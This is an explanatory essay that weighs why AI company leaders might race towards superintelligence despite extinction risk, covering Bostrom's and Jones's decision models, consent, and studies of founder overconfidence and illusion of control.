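According to actuarial tables, a 40-year-old in a rich country has around a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, and a healthy 40-year-old has a lower chance. With a 20% risk from AI, a year's delay is worth it to someone with that 0.2% chance if it cuts the AI risk by more than 0.16 percentage points. The table applies the same formula to other people, using round figures for death rates by age.

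| | Chance of dying this year | Cut needed if AI risk is 20% | Cut needed if AI risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-year-old | 0.2% | 0.16 points | 0.19 points |
| 60-year-old | 1% | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 4.2 points | 5.0 points |

An 80-year-old facing a 5% risk would need a single year of research to remove all of it. For the 40-year-old, almost any progress on safety is enough. (The formula slightly overstates the case for haste, because it ignores the value of the year spent waiting. Counting that year as one of the 1,400 brings the 40-year-old's figure down to about 0.09 points.)

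Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that the average person has 40 years left to live and a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.8% of eight billion people. Most people alive today will die in old age, and assuming a constant risk moves many of those deaths into the next few years, which makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. For a 40-year-old, 2.5% is about twelve times the actual risk of dying in the coming year.

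The difference grows over longer delays. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's average person should launch after about eight months. Now suppose a 40-year-old has a death rate that starts at 0.2% a year and doubles every eight years, roughly as human death rates do. This person would get the most expected years of life by waiting about 13 years, when the risk would be down to 5%.

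So the wish to live for centuries gives a healthy leader in their forties, such as Altman or Amodei, a reason to want superintelligence within their lifetime, but little reason to hurry. A leader would have a reason to hurry if they were old or ill, if delay made superintelligence hardly any safer, or if a rival were going to launch anyway. Waiting could also become more dangerous for everybody. Bostrom worries that systems just short of superintelligence might spread bioweapons or set off a major war. If such dangers added 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of dying, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 point, instead of 0.16 points, to be worthwhile for the 40-year-old.

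### How do discounting and safety progress change the answer?

Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years, which Bostrom models with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 years of present life, and the ordinary one about 18, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%. The 44% figure assumes a constant yearly risk of death. Someone certain to live exactly 40 more years has about 23 discounted years to lose, so their limit is only 28%.

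The table gives some of the delays that Bostrom finds best for his average person. "Safety progress" means the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

| Safety progress | 20% risk, no discounting | 20% risk, 3% discounting | 50% risk, no discounting | 50% risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
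| 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% a year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait achieves nearly everything. Progress at intermediate speeds favours the longest delays.

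Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a 20% risk, 10% yearly progress and 3% discounting, the best delay is 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to zero. If each additional year of life is also worth less than the one before, the best delay rises again to about one year. A leader could therefore defend different launch dates without changing the estimated risk.

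Bostrom also argues that safety progress is likely to speed up once a fully capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, instead of only its weaker predecessors, and use its abilities to speed up their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. In that case, developers should wait about 1.3 years before launching a system that starts with a 20% risk.

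Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and pausing just before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This version of his argument best fits what AI companies do, since it gives even a cautious person a reason to speed up now. But it works only if the companies then pause. A front-runner can pause safely for about as long as its lead lasts, and Bostrom says the current leader, whoever that is, is a few months ahead, which is less than the 1.3-year pause in his own scenario.

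### Would greater wealth be worth the risk?

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) studies a different benefit, economic growth. In its model, a planner decides on society's behalf how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose AI adds 10% to consumption each year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. The planner should continue as long as the growth rate divided by the risk, here 10, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If people initially value a year of life at six years' consumption, the planner should run the AI at first, since 6 is less than 10. As people get richer, though, another holiday or a bigger house adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. The planner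 should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | How long AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The growth and the danger are the same in every row, yet the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in the first row and about a one-in-forty chance in the last.

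Jones's model is about society, but the same logic applies to a single person, and it makes the behaviour of rich leaders harder to explain. Even in the first row, the planner stops once consumption has risen 55-fold. A billionaire who already consumes more than 55 times the average should refuse to start, because little they could still buy would be worth a 1% yearly chance of death. Longer life is different because a billionaire's lifespan is as limited as anyone else's. According to Bostrom, letting AI reduce mortality in Jones's model greatly increases the total risk the planner will tolerate.

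### The Faust parameter

Aaronson based his "Faust parameter", a 2% limit on the extinction risk he would accept from AI, on judgement rather than a model. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things already threaten to wipe people out, and that the hope of AI saving humanity from them is worth a 2% risk.

Under the 1 − 1/k rule, somebody who counted only their own life would set a limit of 2% if success made that life 2% better. Aaronson's limit is also 2%, but he is presumably counting much more than his own years. He could still agree completely with Bostrom's average person, whose limit is 97%, about the danger and about what AI can do for medicine.

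Häggström's point that repeated releases accumulate risk matters most for low limits such as this one. Keeping the total risk below 2% over 35 releases would require keeping the risk of each release below about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. That calculation treats each release as a separate gamble with the same odds. But a safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe too, although later models are more capable and so better able to do harm.

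Häggström doesn't give a number for his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

### Money, power and a place in history

Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want superintelligence sooner, but leaves them out of his calculations. They may be decisive for a leader, because they go mainly to whoever builds superintelligence first.

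Suppose a leader values the long life at 100 units. Launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction. Waiting a year would cut that to 18%, with a 0.2% chance that the leader dies of something else first. If only longevity matters, the leader should wait, because waiting is worth 81.8 units and launching now is worth 80. But if being first also brings a private prize of 10 units, and a year's delay halves the leader's chance of winning it, launching now is worth 88 units and waiting about 86. Any prize above roughly 5 units, a twentieth of the value of the long life, reverses the decision. Launching now also exposes everyone else to two more percentage points of extinction risk, and they get no share of the prize.

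A fairly small private reward can therefore explain a leader's hurry when longevity can't. Money is the least convincing such reward, for the reason Jones's model gives. Power and fame may appeal more to someone who is already rich, because they depend on rank and money can't easily buy them. But they only add to the gain if the gamble succeeds. They don't reduce the loss if it fails, since nobody would be left to remember the winner.

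Such rewards are a real incentive, but the evidence that they motivate particular leaders is thin. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would win, but a person can want to win for safety, for glory, or out of fear of what a rival would do with the technology. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. He bases this largely on the heroic tone of an essay, which is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

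### Wanting to see it, and machine successors

Musk has said that he would at least like to be alive to see AI arrive, even if it went badly. Cured diseases and great wealth depend on things going well, but he would get to see superintelligence either way. In the earlier example, with success worth 1 unit and death a loss of 9, the break-even risk was 10%. If seeing superintelligence is worth 1 unit whatever the outcome, the gain rises to 2, the loss falls to 8, and the break-even risk becomes 20%. Someone who values this would also be in a hurry, because it has to happen in their lifetime. But this was one remark in an interview, and it may have been a way of living with a risk that Musk thought he couldn't prevent.

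A few people, such as Sutton, question whether human extinction would be such a loss if intelligent machines carried on after us. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly takes a similar view. The best-known account comes from Musk, who says that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Musk and Page had fallen out over AI, so Musk's account may be unreliable.

Anyone who does hold this view would count only their own death and the deaths of the people they love as losses, so their break-even risk would be higher. They would still have to believe that the successors would be worth having. A misaligned superintelligence might fill the planet with factories for something pointless, and few admirers of machine intelligence would call that a worthy continuation. The view probably explains little about the leading companies, since neither Page nor Sutton runs one. Häggström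 points out that Bostrom's case doesn't depend on it either.

### Children, parents and future people

A leader who cares about other people has more to weigh than their own lifespan. Bostrom accepts that some people might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. He replies that younger people might equally want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these preferences may roughly cancel out across society.

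For an individual, concern for younger and older relatives need not cancel out. A 40-year-old might care equally about themselves, a healthy child and an 80-year-old parent. On average, the three have about a 1.7% chance of dying in the next year, almost entirely because of the parent. If the risk from AI is 20%, a one-year delay must cut it by about 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 0.16 for the 40-year-old alone. So on a pure count of expected years, love for an elderly parent can be a stronger reason to hurry than self-interest. Many people would still hesitate to risk a child's life to save a grandparent, and the count doesn't include that reluctance.

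Future generations are a bigger omission. Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In earlier work he found that if future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. On that view, ordinary deaths during the delay matter far less than the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a year's delay is worthwhile whenever it cuts a 20% AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. The selfish 40-year-old's threshold is 0.16 points, so a delay that cuts the risk by more than that serves both a healthy leader of that age and future people. The leader's threshold rises with age, so the two interests diverge as the leader gets older.

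In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, one critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that it is useful to work out what a moral position implies, and that governments in practice behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction, which seems right. Most people who value a life in the year 3000 less than their own would still be appalled if nobody were left by then. Bostrom does say that finding the best date overall would require considering factors his paper leaves out.

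### Consent and access to the benefits

A patient with heart disease normally chooses whether to have surgery, but an AI leader is more like a patient who orders it for everyone on the ward, including people who would have refused.

Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He suspects that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess shows how much Bostrom's model assumes about what people want. In his earlier paper, Häggström acknowledges that giving every person a veto would amount to a ban on any project with effects on that scale. He instead proposes democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and later asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

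Bostrom replies to the surgery version of the objection that a patient needs to understand the trade-offs before choosing, and that an analyst can set them out without saying who should make the choice. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help a leader who acts on the calculation, because that leader has already decided who should make the choice.

Consent would matter less if everyone gained equally. In Bostrom's model, everyone gets the 1,400 years. He argues that the poor, the old and the sick would gain most from an early launch because their present lives are shorter or harder, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in a successful launch might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope.

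However, the argument depends heavily on a person's chance of getting the treatment. A leader of the winning company can be nearly certain of getting any treatment that superintelligence makes possible. Someone with a 10% chance of getting it, and an ordinary 40 years otherwise, can expect 176 years from success instead of 1,400, so the highest risk they should accept falls from 97% to 77%. Someone with no chance of getting it, and nothing else to gain from AI, should accept no added risk.

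In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then roughly break even. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, though it yields the same total expected years as the original gamble. The original is more acceptable because everyone faces the same odds, which isn't true of a leader who would be first in line for the benefits.

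## Do founders overestimate their chances?

A risk that looks sensible can still be a mistake if the person taking it has misjudged the odds. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk each helped found an AI company, and psychologists have long suspected that founders overestimate their own chances. Most of the evidence comes from small-business owners, students and ordinary chief executives, and none of the studies below tested the head of an AI company.

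### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that earlier researchers often treated as one. A student who got three answers right on a ten-question quiz but believes it was five has overestimated their score. A student who expects to come top, when half the class did better, has overplaced themselves. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that is 90% sure to contain, say, the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

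Overestimation and overplacement usually go in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate how well they did but think that others did better. On easy tasks they underestimate themselves and think that others did worse. Moore and Healy explain this by what people know. After a quiz, people have a rough impression of their own score and very little idea of anyone else's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand:

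estimate of own score = a × expected score + (1 − a) × impression

estimate of others' scores = b × expected score + (1 − b) × impression

where b is larger than a, because a person's own experience says less about other people. Suppose everyone expected to score 5, a is 1/3 and b is 2/3. If the quiz turns out to be hard and everyone scores 2, each person guesses 3 for themselves and 4 for the others. If it is easy and everyone scores 8, each guesses 7 for themselves and 6 for the others. Nobody here is vain or reasoning badly, yet everyone is wrong about their rank.

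Starting a company is hard, so this theory suggests that founders should rate themselves below their competitors. They don't.

### How sure are new business owners?

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports the classic survey, conducted in 1985, of 2,994 new owners of American businesses, most of whom had started or bought them. On average, they rated their business's odds of success at 8.1 out of 10, and 33% answered 10 out of 10. They rated the odds for "any business like yours" at only 5.9 on average. About 68% gave themselves better odds than similar businesses, and 5% gave themselves worse odds.

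A third of these owners felt certain they would succeed, even though their personal stake should have given them a reason to judge their chances carefully. Half of the owners had invested at least $20,000, and the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more. Poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones. Nine measures of preparation, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave.

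The survey has two weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues didn't follow the businesses to see how many succeeded. Earlier studies had found that 50–71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years, but an owner who sells may have done very well. The owners also answered after they had committed themselves, typically about a year after starting, and people tend to talk up a choice once they have made it, so their optimism may be partly a result of owning a business. An AI leader who sounds confident today could likewise be confident partly because they have already committed themselves.

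In 1997 Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney reported that founders were more overconfident than managers in large organisations. *Entrepreneurial Risk and Strategic Decision Making* (Busenitz, 1999) also compares founders with managers, using 124 founders and 95 managers. Both groups answered five questions, such as whether cancer or heart disease kills more Americans, and said how sure they were of each answer. Someone who is 68% sure on average and gets 60% right is overconfident by 8 points. The founders' average overconfidence was about 6 points higher than the managers', but on a personality questionnaire they showed no greater liking for risk. Busenitz concludes that founders take more risks because they see less risk in what they do.

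Answering five questions about causes of death is very different from running a company. This kind of test also can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is both. However, FORRT's *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1997 study, by Arend and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

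Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2005), in *I think I can, I think I can*, reached a similar conclusion from surveys of more than 40,000 people in 18 countries. People's confidence in their own skills was the main factor in their decision to start a business. The surveys didn't measure actual skill, so some of that confidence may have been justified. Together, these studies suggest that founders differ from other people mainly in what they believe about their prospects, and much less in how they feel about risk.

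### An experiment with crowded markets

Surveys can't show whether confidence causes people to start businesses. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) tested this with a game for groups of 12 to 16 players.

Each player starts a round with $10 and learns how many entrants the market can support. Everyone then decides at the same time whether to enter. Those who stay out keep their $10. If the market can support four, the four highest-ranked entrants share $50 and every other entrant loses $10. If nine people enter, the other five lose $50 in total, so the entrants as a group make nothing.

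In half of the rounds, chance decides the ranking. In the other half, it depends on players' scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz, and nobody learns their rank until the end. Because the same people play both kinds of round, a general taste for gambling can't explain a difference between the two kinds. Players also forecast how many people will enter, which shows whether they enter only because they underestimate the number of competitors.

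More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and the entrants' combined profit fell from about $17 a round to a loss of about $2. The forecasts suggest that overconfidence was the main cause, because entrants expected other entrants to lose money on average but expected to make money themselves.

The effect was largest when the invitation told people that their earnings would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events. People who thought they were good at trivia signed up. Someone who knows more about sport than 80% of people may be only average in a room full of sports fans, but the volunteers kept entering as though they were competing with the general public. Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake reference group neglect.

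Six of their eight sessions included only men. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found much smaller effects. The table shows the entrants' average combined profit per round.

| | Chance decides rank | Skill decides rank |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
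| Camerer and Lovallo, invitation mentions skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Danková and Servátka, ordinary invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Danková and Servátka, invitation mentions skill | $33.33 | $28.54 |

In the original experiment, mentioning skill in the invitation widened the gap between the two kinds of round from $9 to $27. Each surplus entrant costs the group $10, so a $27 gap corresponds to nearly three extra entrants a round. In the replication, the overall gap was about $3, which could easily be chance, and the invitation's wording did not reliably change it. A second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, found no effect of skill or self-selection on entry.

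The original finding may apply mainly to men, or the original study may have overestimated the effect. The replication only slightly supports the first explanation. Men who had answered the invitation that mentioned skill entered a little more often than other men, but that difference, too, was within the range of chance. The heads of the leading AI companies are men, so the original result could still be relevant to them, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

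### Which kind of overconfidence makes people enter?

Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, tried to separate overestimation from overplacement. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz. Participants then chose which quiz to compete on for a prize of $45 or $90, or took a small gamble instead. Entrants who scored higher than the others had better odds of winning.

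About 64% chose the easy quiz, 21% the hard one and 15% neither. People's estimates of how they had scored compared with others predicted their choice, but their estimates of their own scores didn't. Of the 103 people who competed on the easy quiz, 81 would have had higher expected winnings on the hard one, where there was less competition. Cain and colleagues also asked half of the participants to estimate everyone else's scores and choices before choosing a quiz themselves. This made almost no difference, since 65% of them still chose the easy quiz, having considered the competition and expecting to beat it.

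Most people think they are worse than average at hard things, but they can stay out of hard markets. The few who enter believe they are better than average, which helps to explain why founders stay confident in difficult businesses.

The 33 people who chose the hard quiz got an average of 2.3 answers right out of 10 but thought they had got 5.3. They put the average participant's score at 5.1, when it was actually 1.9. They were therefore right to think they were slightly better than average, even though their estimate of their own score was more than twice the true figure. But their competitors had also chosen the hard quiz, so the average entrant had no advantage over them.

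### Could founders simply know more?

Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, call the overconfident entrepreneur "more or less a popular myth". They argue that outsiders see only the average odds, while a founder may have good private information.

Suppose 100 people each have an idea for a business, and 50 of the ideas would succeed. Each person runs a market test that is right 80% of the time. The result is positive for 40 of the good ideas and 10 of the bad ones, and only those 50 people start a business. Without any bias, each founder can correctly put their own odds at 8 in 10 and the odds for an idea of that kind at 5 in 10. These figures are close to the averages that Cooper and colleagues found.

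But if private information fully explained the owners' confidence, about 80% of the businesses should succeed. The older survival figures suggest that fewer do, although they count sold businesses as well as failed ones. Private information also can't justify the certainty of the third of owners who said they were sure to succeed, because no market test is that reliable.

Chwolka and Raith also question whether overconfidence always leads people to start businesses. People who trust their own forecasts too much may give up too quickly after a discouraging one. Even if overconfidence makes people more likely to start a business, most founders may not be overconfident. If one person in ten is overconfident, and overconfident people start businesses twice as often as others, then only 18% of founders are overconfident.

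People may also bet on themselves because they enjoy being in control. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated a 2005 experiment in which participants voted on how to award a bonus. Half could win it by doing well on a test, or a lottery could give everyone an even chance. In the original experiment, most people preferred the lottery when the test was hard and the money was real. In the replication nearly three-quarters preferred the test. Expecting to do well was one reason, but some of those who voted for the test said that they wanted to influence the result. An AI founder might likewise prefer to be the one who builds superintelligence even without believing that they would do it better. (Wanting control is different from the illusion of control, which is a mistaken belief.)

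It is hard to tell from confidence alone whether a founder is biased. There is fairly good evidence that small-business owners tend to overestimate their chances, but a particular founder who expects to do better than average may be right.

### Why can overconfidence pay?

Overconfidence can help a company as well as harm it, so boards and investors presumably have less reason to avoid overconfident leaders. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Siren and colleagues, 2023) combined 199 studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives perform better on average, partly because those executives take more strategic risks. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) found a weak positive relationship.

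Confidence may help executives succeed, but success may also make them confident. Averages of this kind also tell us very little about rare disasters. If a way of running a company carried a 1% chance of ruin each year, researchers who followed 50 such companies for a year would have a 60% chance of seeing none ruined. And a company's results don't include the harm it does to other people.

*Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models how overconfidence could be productive. Each entrepreneur in the model works on a project whose value rises and falls at random. Working on it costs money, and an entrepreneur who quits keeps the best version found so far. All the projects are equally promising, but each entrepreneur believes that their own tends to improve. Each also knows that the others believe the same about their own projects, and thinks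 they are wrong.

An entrepreneur quits when the project has fallen too far below its best. If entrepreneurs don't care about their rank, the largest fall they will tolerate is

σ² × ln(c / (c − μ)) / 2μ

where σ² measures how much the project's value swings in a month, c is the monthly cost, and μ is the monthly improvement that the entrepreneur wrongly expects. Let σ² and c both be 1. A realist, for whom μ is close to zero, quits after a fall of 0.5, having spent 0.25 on average to find something worth 0.5. An optimist who expects an improvement of 0.8 a month quits after a fall of about 1. The optimist finds something worth about 1 on average, but spends about 1 to find it.

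Optimism has doubled the value of the discovery but eliminated the entrepreneur's profit. Society may still gain if other people can use the discovery. In Howes and colleagues' model, optimism raises total output because people persist for longer, but it also makes outcomes more unequal. Comparing countries, they find that entrepreneurship is more common where more people think they have the ability to start a business, while measures of risk tolerance explain little.

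The benefit arises in the model because an entrepreneur who goes too far can always return to the best earlier result, so the worst outcome is wasted money. This may not be possible with AI, since persisting too long with a dangerous system could leave nobody alive to return to an earlier one. Habits that help a founder with ordinary products could therefore be harmful with superintelligence, and the founder would not learn this from years of commercial success.

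### What would overconfidence change for an AI leader?

Founders can overestimate their company's chances without underestimating the chance of extinction. A founder who is certain that their company will build superintelligence may be more afraid of it for that reason, since someone who thinks the technology won't work has little to fear. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% is not denying the danger.

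Leaders who judge the danger correctly may still decide differently if they overestimate their chance of winning. In the earlier example of marginal risk, proceeding raised total risk from 19% to 20%, and the leader was certain to get the private prize if AI went well. If the leader must instead beat rivals to get it, proceeding benefits them only if their chance of winning is above 12.5%. A leader who has a 10% chance but believes it is 50% will go ahead and expose everyone to an extra percentage point of risk.

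Overprecision could also matter because a leader who is too sure of a risk estimate sees no reason to investigate further. Again let success be worth 1 unit and death −9, but leave out the private prize and the rivals. If a leader is sure the risk is 8%, going ahead is worth 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.2 units, so the leader proceeds. Now suppose the evidence really supports two equally likely possibilities, a 1% risk and a 15% risk. The average is still 8%, and going ahead at once is still worth 0.2 units. But if the leader could first find out which is true, and stop if it was 15%, the choice would be worth 0.45 units and the chance of extinction would fall from 8% to 0.5%.

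The leaders' statements show little sign that they think they know the answer precisely, since Amodei and Legg both give wide ranges. The leaders may be more certain about narrower matters, such as whether a particular test would catch a dangerous model.

### "Safer in our hands"

Overplacement fits the AI companies best. A founder can fully accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still believe it would be safer in their hands than in a rival's. Amodei reasons this way about authoritarian powers, and distrust of existing developers has helped create new AI companies.

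Suppose that a rival working alone would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful founder expects to carry only 10%, and to win half the time. The race makes both of them hurry, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The founder therefore expects a total risk of

½ × 13% + ½ × 23% = 18%

and enters the race to make the world safer. If the founder is in fact no safer than the rival, the total risk is 23%. The founder has added 3 points while believing that they removed 2.

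The founder doesn't have to be completely wrong for this to go badly:

| Founder's risk before the race adds 3 points | Founder's chance of winning | Total risk if the founder enters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 18% |
| 14% | 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 20% | 1 in 2 | 23% |
| 10% | 1 in 5 | 21% |

In general, entering makes the world safer only if

chance of winning × (rival's risk − founder's risk) > risk added by racing

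To offset the risk that the race adds, a founder with an even chance of winning must be at least 6 points safer than the rival, and a founder with a one-in-five chance must be at least 15 points safer. Overestimating the chance of winning compounds the error of overestimating one's safety advantage. If both are half what the founder expected, the benefit of racing is a quarter of what the founder thought.

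Whether entering lowers the total risk depends on the difference between the two developers' risks, not on the overall level of danger. Suppose the founder has underestimated everyone's risk by 10 points, so the rival's is really 30% and the founder's 20%. Entering still lowers the total risk by 2 points, from 30% to 28%. Similarly, the people who chose the hard quiz greatly overestimated their own scores but were right to think that they were above average. The founder would be right to enter if the rival could not be stopped, but would badly underestimate the value of stopping both of them.

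### Are the founders really safer?

Some founders may be right to think they are safer than their rivals. A founder who has worked for a rival, as Amodei did at OpenAI, has seen how it treats safety, which is the kind of private information that Chwolka and Raith have in mind. Several founders could be right at once, because each only needs to be safer than whoever would win without them.

There are also reasons to expect founders to make mistakes. According to Moore and Healy, the most striking cases of overplacement involve easy, familiar things such as driving or getting along with others. Founders might be modest about their ability to align a superintelligence because the task is so difficult. But judging whether they would be more responsible than a rival is more like judging their own driving, and most people think they are responsible. Founders also know their own good intentions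 much better than a competitor's.

Founders also can't check their estimates the way a student can by seeing the quiz results, because they will never learn how dangerous the rival would have been alone. The founder's 10% is also a prediction about how a future company will behave under pressure from investors, staff and competitors to hurry. Information about the rival's present conduct doesn't help much with that prediction.

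Reference group neglect can mislead even a founder who judges their own safety correctly. Suppose that the first founder was right, so the total risk is 18%. A second founder, who is equally careful, now joins. All three companies have an equal chance of winning, and the more crowded race adds 6 points to everyone's risk instead of 3. The total is then

⅓ × 16% + ⅓ × 16% + ⅓ × 26% = 19.3%

This risk is lower than the 20% from the original rival alone, so the second founder might feel the decision was justified. But it is higher than the 18% everyone faced before the second founder arrived. The new company takes some of its chance of winning from another careful company, just as the trivia experts in the experiment took prizes from one another.

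A leader who sincerely wants the safest developer to win should be willing to help a rival if independent evaluators judged that rival to be safer. Leaders could agree in advance on the evaluators and what they would measure. Refusing to help wouldn't prove overconfidence, since the evaluators might be poor judges. But a leader who trusted the evaluators and still refused would need a reason for staying in the race other than wanting the safest developer to win.

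## Do leaders overrate their control over the danger?

A founder who thinks superintelligence would be safer under their control must also think that who controls it affects the danger. People can hold this belief about control and still be pessimistic about the technology itself.

Let r be the chance of catastrophe if developers did nothing about safety, and let c be the share of that danger that their work removes. The remaining risk is

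p = r × (1 − c)

An optimist underestimates the initial risk, r, whereas someone with an illusion of control overestimates c, the share of that risk their work can remove. Suppose r is 40% and a person would refuse any risk of death above 10%. They would turn down the 40% risk if it depended on a roll of dice. But if it were an engineering problem, they would accept it once they believed their work could remove more than three-quarters of the risk. If the work removed only half, they would have taken on a 20% risk, twice their own limit, even though they had estimated r correctly.

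A leader's public estimate of the risk presumably already allows for safety work, so an illusion of control would be hidden in it. A leader who states a 25% risk might believe the danger is 50% and expect to halve it. If the company can remove only a fifth of that danger, the risk is 40%. Changing who is in charge would help to distinguish an illusion of control from optimism, because only an optimist should feel just as calm if a stranger ran the project.

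### Langer's experiments

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in a 1975 paper, *The Illusion of Control*. She predicted that people would feel too confident in a game of chance if it resembled a game of skill, for instance because it involved competition or choice. In her first experiment, students cut cards against an opponent, and the higher card won. They could bet up to 25 cents a round. On average they bet about 16 cents against an opponent who acted nervous and 11 cents against one who seemed confident, although the opponent's manner couldn't affect the odds.

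Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe Langer's best-known study, a lottery for office workers. Tickets cost $1 and showed pictures of football players. Langer let 27 people choose a ticket and gave 26 others a ticket that matched one of the chosen ones. Just before the draw, she asked each person what price they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

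In a later experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in another lottery with clearly better odds. Those who had learned their numbers over several days felt more involved in their lottery, and 64% of them kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

This doesn't prove that people thought they could influence the draw. A person might ask for $8.67 because they would hate to sell a ticket that then won. Even people with assigned tickets wanted nearly twice what they had paid.

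### Did the findings hold up?

The lottery result has been hard to replicate. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article in which Kühberger and three colleagues tried four times to reproduce Langer's effect and a related one, and failed each time. Clark and Wohl add that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec had trouble reproducing her results with coins and dice.

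Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran the largest retest, with 17 experiments and over 10,000 people, and registered their plans in advance. According to Clark and Wohl, choosing made very little difference when people guessed dice numbers or picked from identical-looking chocolates. When a prize lay hidden in one of several boxes, a minority did rate their chosen box as likelier to win. But when the researchers also asked before the choice, they found that these people already favoured that box and chose it for that reason.

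Other evidence favors Langer more. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that having a choice raised both people's sense of being lucky and their perceived chance of winning. A 1996 meta-analysis by Presson and Benassi combined over 50 experiments and found an overall effect. The effect was stronger when researchers asked how well people could predict an outcome than when they asked how well people could control it, which fits poorly with a theory about control. Averaging published studies also can't correct for unpublished studies that found no effect, so the large preregistered retest deserves more weight on the narrow question of choice.

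That question matters less for AI than it may seem, since nobody thinks Amodei's or Altman's belief in alignment comes from a choice like picking a lottery ticket. If anything, the experiment with boxes is a reason to look at what people believed about the problem before they took it on.

### People with real control may underrate it

In 2011 Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore varied how much control people really had over a task. People with little control overestimated it, and people with a lot underestimated it. (Harvard later found that Gino had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so it would be unwise to lean on this study alone.)

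Moore's explanation of the quiz results also fits how people estimate their control. Suppose everyone starts from a guess of 50% and moves halfway towards the truth. Someone with no control will then claim 25%, and someone with 90% control will claim 70%.

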